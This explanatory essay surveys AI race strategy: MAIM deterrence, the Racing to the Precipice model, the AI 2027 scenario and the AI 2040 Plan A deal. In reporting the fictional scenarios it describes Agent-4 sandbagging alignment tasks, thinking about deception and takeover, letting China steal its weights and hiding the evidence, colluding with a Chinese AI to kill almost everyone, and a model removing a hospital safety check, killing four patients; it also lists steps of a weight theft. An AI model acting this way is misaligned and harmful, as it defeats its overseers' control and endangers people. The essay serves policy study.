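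Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. It forces the rival to divert money from research to protection, and it shows that worse may follow. A rival that continues anyway reveals its intentions.

The short leads of 2026 strengthen *Superintelligence Strategy*'s case for deterrence in one respect, because an attack that delays the front-runner by six months erases a six-month lead. If both sides are delayed by six months, the gap stays the same and both reach the dangerous stage later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts this delay on both sides as an advantage of deterrence over racing, though the delay makes the outcome safer only if developers use the extra time for safety work.

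### Would strikes escalate?

A state might also hesitate to carry out its threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to accept some risk of American domination than to risk a nuclear response. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

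Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger. States would be tempted to attack a project that threatened their survival whether or not anyone wrote down a doctrine, and an agreed ladder gives both sides time to stop. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself the act of aggression and that norms will come to reflect this, as they did with nuclear deterrence. However, their power grid example weakens their argument. If vague American threats already deter attacks on the grid, they should also deter attacks on the power plants that supply data centres, and the paper's own ladder includes such attacks.

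Hacking and other covert sabotage may also become less effective over time. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to them, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The kind of bug-fixing that Mythos Preview made possible for Firefox could also protect a laboratory's systems.

In 2026 the RAND critics proposed alternatives. Mazarr, who knew of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, suggested that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep investing in AI, watch each other closely, and prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He also suggested hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres so that nobody could hope to disable them in a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise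 want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening because rivals could take it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Much of this disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a thousand small steps, uneven across fields, with no point at which one country could dominate the rest. In that case, a state gives up little by promising not to attack. If a recursion could produce an overwhelming lead within months, a state that kept the promise might be giving up its last chance to act. Progress up to late 2026 has been fast, but rivals have matched each advance within months, which better fits Mazarr's view. However, this is weak evidence about what would happen if research ran without people.

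Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying them gives about 25% for the whole argument. The figures are his own judgment, and he notes that the steps influence one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back hard.

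### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

MAIM requires rivals to know a good deal about each other, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests that such knowledge can be dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

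Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill counts for more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake it, and that is then the follower's chance of success. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 and leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

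Teams that know nothing, not even their own capability, cannot tell whether they are in a close race, and they all settle on the same level of safety. Teams that know only their own capability cut safety if they are weak. With two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
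| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. At full enmity, each additional piece of knowledge adds risk. When enmity and µ are both low, it is safer for teams to know both their own and their rival's capabilities than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

Later work is consistent with this. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a different kind of knowledge, about whether superintelligence is possible. In that model, certainty encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes a pause rational in more cases.

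The 2013 result does not apply directly to MAIM, because no team in the model can stop another. A follower that learns it is close can only take more risks. Suppose instead that the follower could halt the race, and that it values that outcome at 0.6. At an enmity of 0.2, it values the leader's victory at 0.8s, where s is the leader's safety level, so the leader would need a safety level of at least 0.75 to avoid sabotage. Here knowledge makes the race safer, provided that the follower can see the leader's precautions as well as its progress. At full enmity, the leader's victory is worth nothing to the follower, which would sabotage even a perfectly safe project.

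That last case is close to the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which a rival's success threatens a state as much as the rival's failure does. Sabotage would then have to stop the project permanently, because after a delay the race would resume between two teams that knew they were close, and the danger in the original model would return.

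## AI 2027's stolen model and its authors' case for a US-China deal

Plans to guard a lead and plans to threaten a leader both depend on what happens when a rival steals the leading model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) works through such a theft in a month-by-month scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario. In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, describing what its authors think governments should do, in which the United States deliberately gives up much of its lead.

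### The theft

By mid-2026 in the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets, the methods behind a model, which a person can pass on in conversation. The weights are much harder to steal because they fill several terabytes on a closely guarded server, but OpenBrain has reached only level 3 on RAND's security scale, too low to stop a capable state.

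In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence thinks it could steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. It could steal Agent-1, which speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. It decides to wait, and by January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, so no outsider can distil it, but spies inside the company know what it can do.

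In February China's leaders order the theft. An appendix explains how it works:

1. An insider with administrator access, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the attackers a way into 25 servers that are running Agent-2.
2. The attackers take a different 4% of the model from each server, about 100 gigabytes. They also have the encryption keys, so they can send the pieces out encrypted and decode them in China.
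3. Each server sends less than one gigabyte a second and finishes within five minutes. Together the 25 servers use no more than about a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity, which avoids an obvious spike in traffic.
4. The pieces travel to China by several disguised routes. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

In AI 2027, an AI system that monitors traffic detects something unusual and alerts the company, but too late to stop the theft. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it began preparing too late. The file is about 2.5 terabytes, close to the size of Kimi K3's weights, so its size is realistic.

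OpenBrain then closes many of its fast outside connections, and by May a similar theft would take over three months. Its methods are still exposed, because staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. One spy keeps sending methods to Beijing until August, when the government starts wiretapping employees. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, rates the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately.

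The theft gives OpenBrain's best model to DeepCent, but by August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind again. It has half of OpenBrain's computing power and progresses half as fast, and AI 2027 predicts that the gap will widen.

No real theft of this kind had become public by December 2026. The scenario's six-month gap was a good guess. But Moonshot, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers still compete with each other, whereas in the scenario their government is merging them into a single project.

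### What sabotage achieves

The American president answers the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious immediate damage. China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a single site at a nuclear power station and cut the site off from outside networks. A government that steals a model can expect retaliation and prepare for it. Gathering its chips in one place makes them easier to defend against hackers, but it also creates a very large target for missiles. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres, the kind of escalation that *Against racing to AGI* warned of.

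Hacking works better in one of the story's two endings. By December 2027, American cyberattacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25%, partly because it has to check its training data repeatedly for tampering. Two months later, better American AI hackers have raised the slowdown to 40%. A 25% slowdown that lasts six months gains the United States a month and a half, which would help a leader that wanted more time for safety but is far short of the deterrent that MAIM requires. The percentages are guesses, and a real attack could be much more or less effective.

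### Two months ahead

In September 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Then the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover that its work doesn't explain. The team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and design a more transparent system.

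OpenBrain's leaders are interested in a pause, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. At Agent-4's pace, pausing for two months would mean giving up more than eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic research. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, a committee of company and government representatives hears the same arguments in October. The committee votes 6–4, with a different side winning in each of the two endings.

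In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the president agrees. A month earlier, the reason for not slowing down was that the lead was too short. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals, the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone.

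In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and trains a replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up by December.

OpenBrain regains its lead with computing power from its American competitors. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the next five US companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 its AI systems multiply research speed by 200, against 150 for DeepCent's. A country can pool its computing power like this only once, and doing so puts control of superintelligence in the hands of a small committee. AI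 2027 states that this ending is not a recommendation. Even with the new lead, when some of OpenBrain's safety researchers beg for more time in April, the company refuses because DeepCent is too close.

### A lead of one month

A January 2026 variant, which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland helped shape, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. In the original, OpenBrain's competitors trailed by three to nine months. The variant is closer to the real American industry of 2026.

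All three hurry to release products because none can risk slowing down. While updating the software that dispenses medicine in a hospital network, one company's model removes a safety check to save time, and four patients die.

The one advantage of the close race is that when tests suggest Agent-4 is probably misaligned, the president can order it shut down without falling back on a much older system. A rival called Elaris has put more effort into reliability, and its model turns out to be trustworthy and nearly as capable as Agent-4. The president later has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris.

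Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work, and uses that position to let the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed and to hide the evidence. Background checks on staff would not prevent this kind of leak. China then takes the lead for the first time.

The variant ends in a treaty, after an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre and nuclear threats from Russia and China. At first, governments can enforce the treaty only by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The variant also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government more competent, so the small lead does not explain the whole outcome.

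### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and four others, starts from the view that whoever wins the race will have only a small lead and will not slow down alone. If that is right, Plan C fails, because it needs a company with time to spare and the will to use it. *AI 2040* instead proposes an international deal called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to the deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says in its announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, and stresses that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction.

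Kokotajlo explained the four principles of the deal in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

1. Buy time by banning explosive progress driven by automated AI research.
2. Publish all research on how to train AI models, while keeping customers' conversations private.
3. Let many companies in many countries reach the frontier.
4. Make progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, both sides lose the computing power they have built since it began.

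Publishing research ends most leaks, because spies and departing employees no longer have secret methods to take to a rival. It also lets rivals catch up, which the authors want. The weights stay secret to keep terrorists from removing a model's safeguards, so theft of the weights is still a danger.

The United States would lose its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing power, which is easier to hold because chips can't be copied over a network. Kokotajlo calls giving up the algorithmic lead a serious concession to China and thinks it is one reason China might agree. In the scenario, the United States secures a lasting advantage in computing power in return.

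A reader's comment on a version of *AI 2040 Plan A* posted for discussion points out that total transparency is close to the opposite of protecting research from hackers, and that a government cannot undo it later. This is a real weakness, because the fourth principle would reverse the growth in computing power, but everyone would keep the published algorithms.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, though Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare. If the plan does happen, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. If the current race continues, he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. Greenblatt had earlier estimated a 7% risk under his own Plan A, but that figure covered only AI takeover.

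### Mutually assured compute destruction

A pause in AI research would not stop companies from building data centres, so if the deal failed after some years, the race would resume with far more computing power. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson works out how much worse this would be. In Plan A's scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI-driven research about five times as fast.

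| When the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of a burst that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

The authors propose mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in places such as Mongolia, and China in places such as Canada, where the other country could destroy them without attacking its rival's homeland. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If either country cheated, both would lose what they had built since the deal.

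Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes this deal as a version of MAIM. It addresses two of the objections to MAIM. Abecassis thought that states would need inspections before they could make credible threats, and the deal includes them. Mazarr doubted that either country could hit the other's many AI sites without nuclear weapons, but under the deal each country would put its sites within the other's reach.

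Davidson doubts that a country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents the first attack, but here it would stop China from punishing the cheat. China would also lose more than the United States. Counting the older chips both countries keep in storage, China would go from having about half of America's computing power to having a tenth. To prevent the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson also worries that a country might take days to detect cheating and respond, while the research burst might be over in hours.

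Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks each year of the deal gives both countries more reason to keep it, because they would lose more if it broke down. But that loss deters a country from cheating only if it expects the other to carry out the destruction, which becomes less believable as the potential losses grow. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems make the decision without human approval. That would require a great deal of trust in AI, but the plan is meant to gain time until people can trust it.

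Davidson would rather begin by freezing the construction of chips and data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could allow more computing power later, but they would find it very hard to destroy data centres already built. The main drawbacks are that models might become harder to understand, and that better algorithms could leak to secret projects much more easily than hardware could. He isn't sure which approach is safer, and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

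### Cheating, politics and longer halts

AI 2027's authors think secret projects would be too weak to matter. About 99% of the computing power for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the initial equipment for inspecting them would cost less than ten billion dollars. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who appears to be one of the authors adds that a secret project would struggle to stay hidden. But if computing power grew a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and 1% of it still escaped inspection, that 1% would equal the world's total in 2030. Plan A therefore depends on tracking nearly all new chips, so that the hidden share shrinks as the total grows.

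Some critics want a much longer halt. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call a complete shutdown Plan S. He considers it more reasonable than racing or using up a short lead, but objects that any agreement might collapse when a new president takes office. Under Plan A, work towards a solution continues, so the deal does not have to last forever. The co-authors' modelling suggested that about ten years was close to the best length, and the plan allows a longer pause if alignment is still unsolved. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade. He thinks a very large number of trustworthy AIs, doing research at 100 times human speed, might do so in a few years.

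The politics of the deal are harder. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that the scenario has America make only good choices, and he offers it as a minimum standard for judging other proposals. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that presidential candidates would first have to take superintelligence seriously and see it as inseparable from competition with China. Even then, the reader thinks, a president might prefer to nationalise the unpopular AI companies. Kokotajlo's general answer is that people can support the deal for different reasons, including fear of losing control of AI, of a dictatorship or of a world war. By December 2026 the United States and China had made no such deal, and the scenario's authors give it low odds.

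Davidson also fears that Plan A would give China too much. China would catch up with the US in algorithms and come much closer in computing power, and so be in a stronger position if the deal failed. He expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination, but he would like a version that keeps the present balance between the two countries. Kokotajlo replies that negotiators can change the terms if Americans find them too generous.

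Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule he suggests would have companies use, say, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. He expects this to slow China too, because he believes Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If he is wrong, China would have little reason to follow.
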